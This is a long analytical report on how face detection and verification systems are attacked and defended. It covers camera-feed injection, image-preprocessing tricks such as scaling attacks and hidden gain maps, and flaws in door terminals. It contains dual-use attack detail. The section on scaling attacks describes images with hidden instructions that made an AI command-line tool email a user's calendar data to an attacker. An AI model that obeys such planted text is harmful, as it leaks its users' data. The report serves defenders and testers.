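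An attacker has time to set up equipment at an unattended site, and the cameras there may be using infrared at night. If nobody responds to a blocked camera, the attacker is still better off covering the lens with a sticker. Interfering with light is worthwhile when a blocked lens would bring a guard within minutes but a striped or slightly overexposed picture would not. An operator who installs a tamper alarm should therefore also test whether it reacts to an infrared lamp and to flickering light.

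## Replacing the camera feed

An attacker who aims a laser at a lens is limited to what the camera records, but one who controls the device behind the lens can replace the picture, so distance, lighting and camera height no longer matter. Of the three example deployments, the bank's selfie check is the most exposed to these injection attacks, because its software runs on the phone or laptop of the person it is checking.

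### A correct result from a false picture

An app gets its frames from the operating system, so whoever controls the operating system chooses where those frames come from. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, accepts that an app cannot be sure its data came from the real camera.

When an attacker replaces the camera feed, the face detector still works correctly, since it gives a convincing face a high score whatever the source. The result still counts as a false face, but retraining the classifier or raising its threshold wouldn't prevent it, because the picture has all the features of a real face.

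The attacker can also adapt the picture to the detector. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe an impostor who rescales a victim's picture during the session, which would satisfy an app that asks the customer to come closer. Some apps run their first face check on the phone, where an attacker can study the model. According to Trend Micro's *AI vs AI*, some providers use images of only 128 by 128 pixels for this check, which works with poor cameras but also makes it easier for a face-swapped video to pass. At that size, a face that fills 60% of the image's width is about 77 pixels wide, so a blurred edge around the jaw may disappear.

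According to the ISO/IEC draft, the false picture must not only be detected as a face but also look natural enough to pass any checks for attacks, pass any checks on picture quality, and match the targeted person's reference.

### Where false images get in

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, discussed injection at its Authenticate 2026 conference. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) summarises a talk by Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics. He named three places where false images can enter: the camera feed, the app or device, and the link between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. He also described six methods, which fit those places roughly as follows:

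| Method | How it works | Place of entry | Deployments within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software virtual camera | Software that the operating system treats as a camera plays supplied video | Camera feed | Selfie check |
| Hardware virtual camera | A plugged-in device identifies itself as a camera and sends supplied video | Camera feed | Selfie check; door terminal if someone opens the casing |
| External video capture card | An adapter passes on another machine's video output as if it came from a camera | Camera feed | Selfie check; door terminal if someone opens the casing |
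| Mobile device emulator | A computer imitates a phone, including its camera | Device | Selfie check in a phone app |
| Function hooking | Software intercepts the app's request for a frame and returns a different one | App | Selfie check |
| Man-in-the-middle attack | The attacker replaces images on their way to the server | Link to the server | Selfie check; shop camera; door terminal if it sends pictures over a network |

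Some methods are more useful than others. Allgrove said that emulators "mostly don't work" against products that look for injection. He also said that suppliers disagree about which parts of the path they protect, and that some don't consider themselves responsible for the data once the app has processed it. A bank that buys its app from one company and its server software from another could therefore leave the link between them unprotected.

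The effort needed to replace the camera feed depends on the device the customer uses. According to the ISO/IEC draft, many kinds of software can imitate a camera or intercept its data on a computer. On a phone, the attacker may need to remove the maker's restrictions, by rooting an Android phone or jailbreaking an iPhone, and to understand how the app works. Some attackers can do without that understanding by installing a modified operating system that already contains a virtual camera. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Allgrove says that Apple devices are vulnerable too, but that most attacks use Android.

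Unlike a customer's phone, the door terminal belongs to the company, so an intruder would have to open its casing in the street or break in over the office network before replacing any frames. The company also knows which camera the terminal contains, so the software can reject any other. At installation, the company can give the camera and the processor a shared secret key and have the processor reject any frame that the camera has not authenticated. A bank can't do this because its customers use thousands of different phone models.

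The rewards also differ. An intruder who defeats one terminal gets through one door, but a fraudster can use a prepared phone against many accounts. At the shop, anyone who replaced the entrance camera's video with a recording of an empty doorway would be completely hidden, but whether they could do so depends on the security of the camera and its network. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* see a similar weakness in border control, where guarded sites resist photos and masks well but send more and more of their data over digital links.

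### What the tests have shown

Criminal cases from China have shown that injection works against real services. Newer evidence comes mostly from companies that test or sell defences.

In December 2025, MITRE, an American research organisation, added a case to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case came from the in-house attack team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the team made live face-swapped video from publicly available pictures of its targets. An Android app then replaced the phone's camera feed with that video. The phone was not rooted, so a check for rooting would not have detected the attack.

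In a simulated account opening with a financial services app, run in a test environment, the team passed under a false identity and the liveness check raised no alarm. This proves that the method can work, but not how often, because there is no count of failed attempts. iProov also benefits when buyers doubt other companies' liveness checks.

A second company, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, tested a live Google product. On 23 July 2026 Google introduced a selfie video that people can use to recover access to a personal account. The user records a short video while following instructions to move their head, and Google keeps it as a reference. *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* (Khambholia, 2026) reports that a Reality Defender team member followed the instructions in real time on a Windows laptop while commercial software replaced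 their face with another person's. Google's system accepted the synthetic face as the reference in both attempts.

Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 5%. Khambholia makes no claim about other devices or accounts. The account belonged to the company, and nobody tried to use the synthetic face to get back into it or into anyone else's. Google told users that it relies on several layers of security, and the test did not reach any that apply at a later sign-in. The test does show that following an instruction to turn the head proves only that someone is there, because the operator was a live person who turned their head.

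In August 2026 the news site Cybernews published findings on a toolkit for Android phones, announced in *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026). ID Tech's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) gives the details. Most identity apps photograph a document with the rear camera and then film the customer with the front one, and the toolkit can replace the two feeds separately. It imitates the movement and timing of an ordinary camera, and it can also change what the phone reports about its model, location and security.

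The toolkit needs a rooted phone with extensive changes, and Cybernews thought that few people may have downloaded or used it. The researchers found no evidence that any identity service had accepted a false identity through it. The toolkit is therefore good evidence of what attackers are trying to build, but it does little to show which checks they can get past. However, someone who has prepared such a phone can try it against several services.

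Most of the figures on the growth of injection attacks come from companies that sell defences against them. iProov (2023) reported that injection attacks were five times as common as presentation attacks on the web, and that they rose 149% on the mobile web between the first and second halves of 2022. index.vn's *Biometric authentication no longer secure as cybercriminals can bypass bank security systems* quotes the security firm Talsec, which had helped deal with about 30 virtual-camera attacks in a year, up from fewer than 10 in 2023. Biometric Update, which publishes a market report on injection detection with the consultancy Goode Intelligence, forecasts that annual injection attempts will grow from 122 million in 2026 to 301 million in 2028.

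All of these figures come from vendors or market analysts. They count attempts, most of which may fail, and a vendor's count also rises when it gains customers or gets better at detecting attacks. Biometric Update's article on the standards work misreports the forecast as more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, apparently confusing attacks with the 4 billion checks a year that the market report expects companies to run.

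### Recognising a virtual camera by its behaviour

One way to detect injection is to test the camera instead of analysing the picture. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity company Verigram published a method for this in December 2025. During a check in a web browser, their program requests changes to the camera's picture height and frame rate several times. It records the settings it requested, the settings the browser reported, what the camera delivered and how long each change took.

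A change of settings can reveal a virtual camera. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one can switch almost at once. A virtual camera may also report that its settings have changed when the picture has stayed the same.

The paper compares one genuine session with one attack session on the same operating system and browser. The real camera took between 57 and 262 times as long as the virtual one for four of the six changes in picture height, and almost the same time for the other two. When larger pictures were requested, the real camera supplied them up to its limit of 1,080 lines, while the virtual camera stayed at 360. Neither signal is proof on its own, since a cheap webcam may also have a low limit.

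The researchers collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attack sessions. They trained three models on 60% of the data, used 20% for adjustment and kept 20% for testing, which leaves about 6,000 genuine sessions and 560 attacks. The usual measures are APCER, the share of attacks that the check wrongly accepts, and BPCER, the share of genuine sessions that it wrongly rejects. The results at three settings were:

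| APCER | BPCER | Attacks accepted, of about 560 | Genuine sessions rejected, of about 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 56 | 876 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 6 | 4,098 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | Fewer than 1 | 5,502 |

At the loosest setting, the check turns away one in seven genuine customers and still lets through one in ten attacks. At the next setting, it turns away two in three genuine customers. The test's 560 attacks are too few to measure the strictest setting properly, because a single accepted attack is 0.18% of the total.

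The paper's discussion is more favourable than these figures. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe the rate of false rejections as low and suggest that a service could use the model for a first screening "without significantly impacting user experience". They acknowledge that the strictest setting is unusable and recommend a loose one alongside a liveness check and other tests. Even then, asking a rejected customer to try again may not help, since the same camera will probably respond in the same way. The researchers also report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but give no figures.

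The model may also have done well partly by learning to recognise computers, whose cameras respond differently from those on phones. Desktop and laptop computers accounted for 57% of the attack sessions but under 10% of the genuine ones, so rejecting every computer would have stopped most of the attacks and turned away few genuine users, without testing any camera. The imbalance was greater for Chrome on Linux, the combination used in both example sessions, with 116 attacks and three genuine sessions in the dataset.

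Blocking virtual cameras by name would have been less effective. The software could be identified in only 734 of the 2,812 attack sessions (26%), because most attackers hid the name or replaced it with something like "front". The researchers therefore left names out of the model.

Attackers can also falsify the responses. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues thought this would probably take more effort than it was worth. The toolkit that Cybernews described eight months later already imitated camera timing, although nobody has tested it against this model. The study also excluded attacks that overwrite the feed after a real camera has delivered it. Hooking is one such attack, so queries to the camera would return genuine responses.

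### Other checks and how they fail

**Device attestation.** The phone's protected hardware or the maker of its operating system signs a statement about the state of the device and the app, and the bank's server verifies the signature. This can expose a rooted phone or an emulator, but it would not have exposed iProov's phone, which was not rooted. Attestation also fails if the attacker obtains working signing keys, and the files that Cybernews collected included such key material. Cybernews advises services to verify each statement on the server with a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and to treat a good result as one signal among several. A browser usually gives the server less information about the device than an app does, as Haider points out in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*

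**Signed capture** means that the camera itself signs each picture before any other software can touch it. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection. If the app signs the picture instead, an attacker who hooks the app before the signing step gets a valid signature on a false frame. Even a signature from the sensor proves only that the sensor took the picture, so a video on a screen in front of it would still pass the signature check. Signed capture fits the door terminal much better than the selfie check, because the company chooses the terminal's camera.

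In one random light challenge, which biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers described at the Authenticate conference, the customer's screen shows shapes in a random order and the server checks that their reflections appear in the customer's eyes in the same order. An attacker has to add the right reflections to the false face in real time. If the challenge shows a sequence of four, each chosen from four shapes, there are 256 possible sequences, so a video made in advance has a 1 in 256 chance of passing. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 32%, so the service also has to limit attempts.

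The front of the eye acts as a curved mirror, in which a phone screen 7 cm wide and 30 cm away appears about 0.9 mm wide. That is four or five pixels in a picture where the face is 800 pixels wide. Glasses or daylight can add other reflections, so a check for the screen's reflection may also reject genuine customers. Software trained to draw reflections on a swapped face would defeat the check.

For challenges that ask the user to move, the ISO/IEC draft suggests offering more than 100 possible orders of movements, choosing the order on the server and encrypting it, so that attackers can't prepare a video for each. This works against recordings but does little against a live face swap like the one in the Google test, because the operator can do what the app asks.

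**Motion-sensor consistency.** A person taking a selfie lifts the phone, steadies it and lowers it again, and the phone's accelerometer records this. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026), in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, recorded 375 selfies by 30 people, all sitting down and using the same model of phone. They trained models on the genuine recordings and tested them on three substitutes for an attack:

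| Substitute for an attack | Recordings | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lying on a table or in a mount, filming another screen | 6 | 0% |
| Phone held in the hand, filming another screen | 11 | 18.2% |
| Genuine movement, shifted by 1.5 to 3 seconds | 18 | 77.8% |

These figures come from the model with the lowest average, 32.0%, which also rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies. They are based on very few recordings: the 18.2% is two of 11 recordings, and zero acceptances in six is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

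None of the three was an actual injection. Rantahalvari and colleagues note that someone who replaces the feed on a rooted phone while holding it normally will produce genuine movement, which this check can't reject. Cybernews suggests a stricter test that compares movement in the video with the sensor readings, so the background has to shift when the phone does. An attacker would then need to falsify both together. The check doesn't work on a laptop without motion sensors.

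**Picture analysis.** Software can also look for traces of face swapping, such as blur around the mouth. These traces are absent when the attacker injects unaltered footage of the victim. In Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, Filip Stiglic of the identity company Innovatrics gives the example of people filmed without their knowledge. Such footage can't respond to a random instruction, so picture analysis and random challenges can each catch some attacks that the other misses.

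### What the standards test

Liveness certification under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, covers only what someone shows to the camera, so a product could pass every test and still accept an injected video.

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, which covers attacks that replace the data after capture. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* describes it as a provisional specification with an initial life of three years. The specification does not cover presentation attacks or the quality of cryptographic protections. Attestation and signed capture depend on those protections, so a buyer who relies on either method needs a separate security test.

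The ISO/IEC draft builds on the European text and sets out how such a test would work. A laboratory first tries to inject any image, then tries different kinds of false image. Level 1 can be the developer's own declaration. Level 2 requires at least ten kinds of false image, two injection methods and 25 person-days. Level 3 requires at least 15 kinds, three methods and 30 person-days. If the laboratory gets past the product once, it has identified a weakness, which it confirms by repeating the attack. The result is a pass or a fail and doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in use.

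A product can also pass when the laboratory knows a way around it, because the draft scores each successful attack for attack potential and ignores those that score above the level of the test. Under the general Common Criteria table, the injected video attack on the selfie check scored 14 for devising it and 4 for repeating it. The draft assigns points differently and would give the attack about 17 in total. That is in the "basic" band, so even a Level 2 product has to stop it.

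The laboratory must also check that the product accepts genuine users, and the draft gives a BPCER above 15% as an example of a failing result. At its loosest setting, the browser model by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues would only just meet that limit. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports a test of Innovatrics' software for iPhone apps in which no attack passed and the BPCER was 1.3%. The comparison isn't fair, because an iPhone app can check more than a web page can, and laboratory volunteers use a narrower range of devices than the users in 30,000 real sessions. The result also doesn't cover the company's software on Android or in a browser.

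European rules are starting to require this testing. According to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*, the newly certified supplier Veridas says that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, makes the test mandatory. Financial institutions must comply with the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas benefits commercially if buyers believe few competitors will be ready.

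The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, will probably come later. Its project page lists it as a working draft with the comment period closed. In February 2026 Allgrove expected it to take almost two more years. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a test laboratory, gives 2027 as the planned date. A separate ISO/IEC project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, covers testing deepfake detectors and is at an earlier stage.

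In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), finalised in July, require remote identity services to use technical controls against false sensors and to analyse all submitted pictures and video for signs of forgery. Services must test their analysis software on available fakes and document how many it misses. The guidelines only recommend device attestation and authenticated sensors. They require that fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks succeed, but set no numerical limit for injection attacks, so a service could meet the false-sensor requirement with a virtual-camera check that misses many attacks.

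The FIDO Alliance has brought its certification closer to NIST's rules by requiring more test subjects and setting stricter error limits. Its requirements for face verification also cover injection attacks, but Haider notes that they don't oblige an independent laboratory to carry out such attacks. Buyers may struggle to tell these schemes apart. In October 2026 the face recognition company Paravision proposed a discussion group within the Kantara Initiative to compare them. Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* quotes the company's complaint that the industry has "no shared way of talking about injection attacks".

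## Image handling before the detector

Even when the camera is genuine and nobody has tampered with the path from it, the detector can receive a different version of a picture from the one people see. Preprocessing software first decodes the file, turns it upright, converts its colours, and crops and shrinks it. Staff usually look at the original picture, which other software has prepared for their screen. Differences between the two versions can hide a face from the detector or give it a face that staff never see.

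Evtimov and colleagues point out that customers of an online vision service can replace the whole image, while most other attackers have to project something or make a physical object, which costs much more. An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel and metadata tag in it, whereas one in front of a fixed camera can't edit the file but can choose where to stand and how fast to walk.

| Step | Possible difference | Can an uploader cause it? | Can a person at a fixed camera cause it? |
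|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The file holds a second picture | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Upright on screen, sideways in the detector | Yes | No |
| Colour conversion | Red and blue change places | Normally an operator's fault | No |
| Resizing | The small picture shows something else | Yes | No |
| Cropping and tiling | The face lies outside the crop or across a border | Yes | Yes, by standing there |
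| Frame sampling | The face appears only in frames the system skips | Yes, in a video | Yes, by moving quickly |
| Compression | Small faces lose detail | Yes | Only by standing further away |

### Files that hold two pictures

*Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes that the JPEG standard doesn't require every decoder to produce identical pixels. These small differences hardly affect detection. In *SysNoise* (2023), changing the decoder lowered the average precision of general object detectors by at most 0.04 points. Average precision is a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections.

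The gap between what a person sees and what the model receives is much larger when a file contains more than one picture. In a PNG file, each pixel can have a colour and a degree of transparency. A photo viewer blends the pixel with the background, but a program that discards the transparency passes the raw colour to the model. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) used this mismatch to give people and models different images, and *Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, 2025) extended it to object detection in video.

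JPEG files don't support transparency, but Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, found another way to hide a picture in them. Many recent phones save photos with a gain map, which tells a high-dynamic-range screen how much to brighten or darken each pixel. Software that doesn't support gain maps reads only the ordinary picture. The researchers computed gain maps that, when applied, turned one picture into an unrelated one.

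None of six commercial moderation services or nine general AI models flagged any of 100 sexual images hidden this way, though all 15 had flagged the same images when given them directly. The older transparency method got past five of the services but only one of the models.

These tests didn't involve faces, but a publisher that blurs faces in uploaded street photos could have the same problem. Its detector would receive an image of an empty street, while readers with suitable screens would see a person. The trick fails if the publisher discards the gain map before showing the photo.

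Shen and colleagues also built a check that compares the two pictures in a file. It caught all 600 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 134 ordinary phone photos, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

### Sideways faces

Phones often store a photo as the sensor recorded it and add a tag that gives its orientation. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) explains that JPEG leaves rotation to each application, while the decoder for the newer JPEG XL format rotates the image automatically. If a program ignores the tag, a face that is upright in a photo viewer reaches the detector sideways, well past the 45-degree tilt at which Google warns that its detector may miss faces.

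Software often ignores a photo's orientation tag. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) examined five models that reconstruct scenes from photographs, and four ignored it. Obeying the tag doesn't always work either, because in one photo set all 34 sideways pictures were tagged as upright. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that the researchers' own software was also ignoring the tag, which affected 28 of 100 images. They switched all 13 places in the code that loaded images to one shared routine.

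The fault can also affect only one brand of phone. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of cloudy water, describes a model trained on Samsung photos and tested on Huawei photos, which the phone had stored in a different orientation. Rotating the Huawei photos to match cut the average error by about 7%. In a selfie check, the same fault could make customers with one brand of phone fail repeatedly, which might look like a wave of fraud.

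An uploader can also deliberately set the orientation tag so that a reviewer sees an upright face but the detector misses it. This could keep a photo out of a face search or help a fraudster get a bank to pass a case from software to a person.

### Colours

Many video systems store brightness for every pixel but colour only once for each block of four. In the *SysNoise* tests, converting pictures to a video colour format and back lowered object detectors' scores by at most 0.36 points.

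Swapping red and blue is a more serious mistake. OpenCV stores the blue value first and most other libraries store red first, so code that mixes up the two orders can give a detector images in which people have blue skin. A saved copy of the input may not reveal the mistake. If the model needs red first but receives blue first, a picture saved with OpenCV will still look normal, because its saving function also takes blue first.

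### Image-scaling attacks

In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced image-scaling attacks, which alter a large picture so that it shows something else after software shrinks it. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why they work. Many methods of shrinking read only some of the pixels, so an attacker who changes just those pixels controls the small picture and leaves most of the large one alone. The share of pixels that a method reads is at most

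(pixels read across × pixels read down) ÷ (shrink ratio across × shrink ratio down).

Shrinking a 3840 by 2160 frame to 640 by 360 has a ratio of 6 in each direction, so each new pixel replaces a block of 36:

| Method | Pixels read per block of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 2.8% |
| Bilinear without smoothing | At most 4 | 11% |
| Bicubic without smoothing | At most 16 | 44% |
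| Area averaging | 36 | 100% |

With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker needs to set only 230,400 of about 8.3 million pixels.

Bilinear sampling can be weaker than the table suggests. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that bilinear scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow is effectively nearest-neighbour sampling when the ratio is an odd whole number, because the sampling point falls on one pixel instead of between several. Shrinking by 5 therefore reads 1 pixel in 25 (4%), a smaller share than shrinking by 6. The common step from 1920 by 1080 to 640 by 360 has a ratio of 3 and reads 1 pixel in 9. An uploader who can choose the picture's size can also choose the ratio.

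In the 2020 study, researchers attacked a classifier of everyday objects and asked 36 people what they saw in the altered pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. Participants always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, which read more pixels as the ratio grows.

Area averaging gives every pixel equal weight, which removes the unevenness that the attacker exploits. Attackers who knew about this defence could still control the downscaled image in every test, but they typically had to overwrite about half of the original, and never less than 28%. The hidden picture was then visible in the original every time.

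This protects a system only if a person looks at the full-size picture. Where software alone decides, an uploader can submit the picture they want the detector to receive. The attack also needs exact control of individual pixels, which a printed pattern can't provide after passing through a lens, a sensor and video compression.

Area averaging takes longer than nearest-neighbour sampling. The researchers found the extra time negligible compared with the running time of the large classifier they tested, but it would matter more with a small detector such as YuNet. They also propose a filter that rebuilds the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours before the image is shrunk. It restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures.

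Detection is less dependable. In the 2023 study, a check for the regular grid of altered pixels caught nearly every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90% of those that changed a small area, but attackers who knew about the check could evade it. Comparing the suspect pixels with their neighbours held up better, but caught only about three in four of the small-area attacks. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most defences fail when the attacker targets the scaling step and the model behind it together.

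### Scaling attacks since 2020

In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that nobody had yet reported a real scaling attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Researchers at Trail of Bits later demonstrated the method on commercial products, using pictures with written instructions that became readable only after shrinking (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). One such picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool email a user's calendar data to an attacker. The team first had to send test patterns to each product to work out how it shrank images.

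Attackers can succeed more often by adjusting the picture based on the model's responses. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that this raised the success rate from 32.1% to 84.5%. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues averaged a 58.75% success rate on four commercial models, but their pictures changed a web-browsing agent's actions only about 4% of the time.

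All three studies hid text from people so that a model would read it. The shrinking happens before any model runs, so the same technique could add or remove a face. However, these success rates don't show how often it would fool a face detector.

### Faults in resizing

Shrinking also causes errors when nobody is attacking. The detector misses faces that fall below its minimum size, as in the earlier camera calculations. Squeezing a wide frame into a square distorts faces. Resizing a frame from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 640 by 640 turns a face 60 pixels wide and 80 high into one 20 wide and 47 high. Adding blank strips to make the frame square before resizing avoids this distortion.

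In the *SysNoise* tests, changing the resizing method after training lowered one object detector's score from 37.36 by up to 3.15 points. But the face recognition attacks that Croft and colleagues tested hardly depended on the resizing method.

Staff can increase the risk of a false match by marking a face by hand when the detector has rejected it as too small. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) tested a recogniser on faces reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. More than 10% of searches for women returned a false match.

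### Crops, tiles and skipped frames

Some software crops each frame to a central square before detection, which discards 44% of the width of a 1920 by 1080 frame. Staff at a monitor can see someone walking along a wall at the edge of the frame, but the detector never receives that part. Anyone who discovers the blind strip can use it without technical skill.

Another approach cuts the frame into tiles and searches each at full resolution, so that small faces are not shrunk. A tile border can split a face in two, and the detector may miss both parts. If a 3840 by 2160 frame is cut into 640 by 640 tiles, the borders split almost one in five faces measuring 60 by 80 pixels, assuming random positions. Overlapping the tiles by 80 pixels keeps each of these faces whole in at least one tile and raises the number of tiles from 24 to 28. Larger faces need a separate search of the whole frame, shrunk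 to fit.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) reports that tight crops around a detected face are less robust when the person isn't facing the camera, which affects later matching but not detection.

Systems also skip frames to reduce computation. If a system examines one frame every three seconds, a third of the people who cross the camera's useful area in two seconds will not appear in any examined frame. At one frame every five seconds, that share rises to 60%. Someone who runs across in 0.7 seconds has a 30% chance of avoiding a system that checks once a second. An overloaded server may drop frames without warning, so the operator should record the time of each frame the detector processes.

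An uploader who knows which frames of a video the system checks can fool it by replacing only those frames. If the system checks one frame per second of a 30-frame-per-second video, that is about 3% of the frames, and a viewer would see only brief flickers. Checking frames at random times makes this attack much harder.

### Compression

Compression affects small faces most because they contain little detail. Repeated saving can also destroy evidence of forgery. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tested software that recognises AI-generated images and found that one extra resize and JPEG save accounted for most of the software's loss of accuracy on one set of pictures. A bank that looks for traces of face-swapping should therefore check the selfie as it arrived, before shrinking it for the detector.

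### Flaws in the decoder

Image decoders also have security flaws, like other software. In September 2023, Google fixed one (CVE-2023-4863) in libwebp, a library that decodes WebP images, and warned that a working attack already existed. A crafted image could make the library write outside its allotted memory, which can let an attacker run their own code. Pillow and OpenCV's Python packages both included copies of libwebp, so a face service that accepted uploads could have been exposed without its operator knowing that it used the library.

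An attacker who takes over the server through a flaw in its image-handling code might read the enrolled faces or change a match result. The picture used in the attack doesn't have to contain a face. Someone in front of a fixed camera can't use such a flaw, because the camera creates the file, but someone on the camera's network might send the recorder a malformed video.

The operator should accept only the image formats the service needs and install library updates promptly. Decoding uploads in a separate process with no access to enrolled faces also helps. A limit on image dimensions prevents a simple denial-of-service attack, because a plain picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels can be a small file but takes up 1.2 gigabytes once decoded in colour.

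### Checking the detector's true input

The most useful record is the exact array of numbers that the detector receives, saved after all preprocessing, without further compression, along with its colour order. A 640 by 360 colour image takes about 0.7 megabytes. A bank that checks 10,000 selfies a day would need 7 gigabytes a day to keep them all. A shop camera at ten frames a second would need almost 600 gigabytes a day, so the shop should keep only the frames behind alerts and a random sample. Missed faces produce no alerts and will appear only in the random sample. These records contain faces, so the operator should delete them after a short, fixed period.

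Someone then has to compare the saved arrays with the original images. Software can shrink each original again by area averaging and measure the difference between the result and the saved array. A large difference points to a scaling attack, a wrong crop, a missed rotation or swapped colours. Reviewers should see the detector's version beside the original. Trail of Bits similarly recommends showing users the image that the model receives, and prefers limiting upload size to shrinking images.

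Training, testing and live use should share one decoder and one resizing method. In the *SysNoise* tests, an image classifier trained with one resizing method scored 76.6% with that method but 72.1% with another. Training with a random mix of methods kept the score between 75.8% and 76.4%, so it is a reasonable alternative for a supplier whose customers use different hardware. A fixed decoder still needs security updates, and the operator should repeat the tests after each one.

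A good rotation test uses one photo saved in eight versions, one for each standard orientation tag, with the pixels arranged so that every version looks upright in a viewer. The detector should find the same face in all eight. The test should also include a photo with no tag and one with the non-standard value 0, which the Huawei phone wrote. To test size limits, the operator can shrink a face step by step past the published minimum, note where detection stops, and repeat the test with the face on a tile border and at the edge of the frame.

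## Devices, settings and enrolled faces

The software that decodes and shrinks a picture runs on a computer, which in a door terminal or network camera is often in the same casing as the lens. The computer has an operating system, a network connection, administrator accounts and often a service port. An attacker who takes control of it can change which faces the system reports, which faces it has enrolled, or the signal to the lock without altering the classifier.

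### Four door devices in 2020

In 2020, Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues tested four face recognition devices for the security company Trend Micro (*Identified and Authorized*). They put each device on an isolated network, along with its management server if it had one, and recorded the traffic.

| Device | Main weaknesses | What the researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTeco FaceDepot 7B | Unencrypted traffic, Android software last patched in 2016 | Enrol a stranger, create an administrator, copy staff photos |
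| Hikvision DS-K1T606MF | Apparently unencrypted traffic | Copy photos during enrolment, but not add a user |
| Telpo TPS980 | Administrator password obtainable from the serial number on the back, open USB port | Change users, switch off the liveness check, copy enrolled photos |
| Megvii Koala, offline version | Unencrypted traffic, no password on the liveness setting | Open the door with a photo sent over the network |

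The ZKTeco terminal identified itself to its server by sending a secret value, unencrypted, in every request. Anyone on the network who read the value could pose as the terminal, and the value still worked two weeks later. The researchers used it to enrol a made-up user, and the server copied that user's record to every connected terminal.

Megvii's tablet only took pictures, while a server did the recognition. The researchers posed as the tablet and sent the server a photo of an enrolled person. The server also let the sender set the liveness threshold, so they could turn off the liveness check. In a separate attack they needed no face, because the switch that released the lock accepted any "open" command from the office network. Megvii fixed that flaw in devices it produced from August 2020.

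The Telpo terminal stored enrolled photos in files named after the people pictured, and anyone who connected to its USB port could copy them. The port is on the back, so an intruder would have to get behind the device. The intruder could then print a photo to show at the same door or make a fake video to use elsewhere.

### Later flaws and real break-ins

Researchers have kept finding similar flaws. Kaspersky (2024), a security company, reported 24 in a ZKTeco terminal that other companies sell under their own brands, so a buyer may not know who made it. Some let an attacker add a stranger's photo to the gallery, and others gave the attacker full control of the device. Another problem was that a crafted QR code could make the terminal treat its holder as the last person it had admitted. Kaspersky did not know whether ZKTeco had issued fixes.

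Talos (2026), Cisco's security research group, found that an attacker on the same local network could run their own code on two kinds of Hikvision face terminal without logging in. Talos told Hikvision in October 2025, Hikvision released a fix on 12 January 2026, and Talos published the details on 18 March. Customers had about nine weeks to install the fix before the details became public.

*Anviz Multiple Products* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that attackers could alter the configuration of two Anviz devices, the CX2 Lite and the CX7, or take full control of them. The flaws affect every version of the devices' software and have no fix, and Anviz did not respond to the agency. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Owners can isolate the devices from other networks or replace them.

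According to *CVE-2026-8598* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, some ZKTeco cameras expose their account credentials through an undocumented network port that requires no login. TechRadar's *Honeywell CCTV cameras vulnerable to hijacking* describes a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account by changing its recovery email address.

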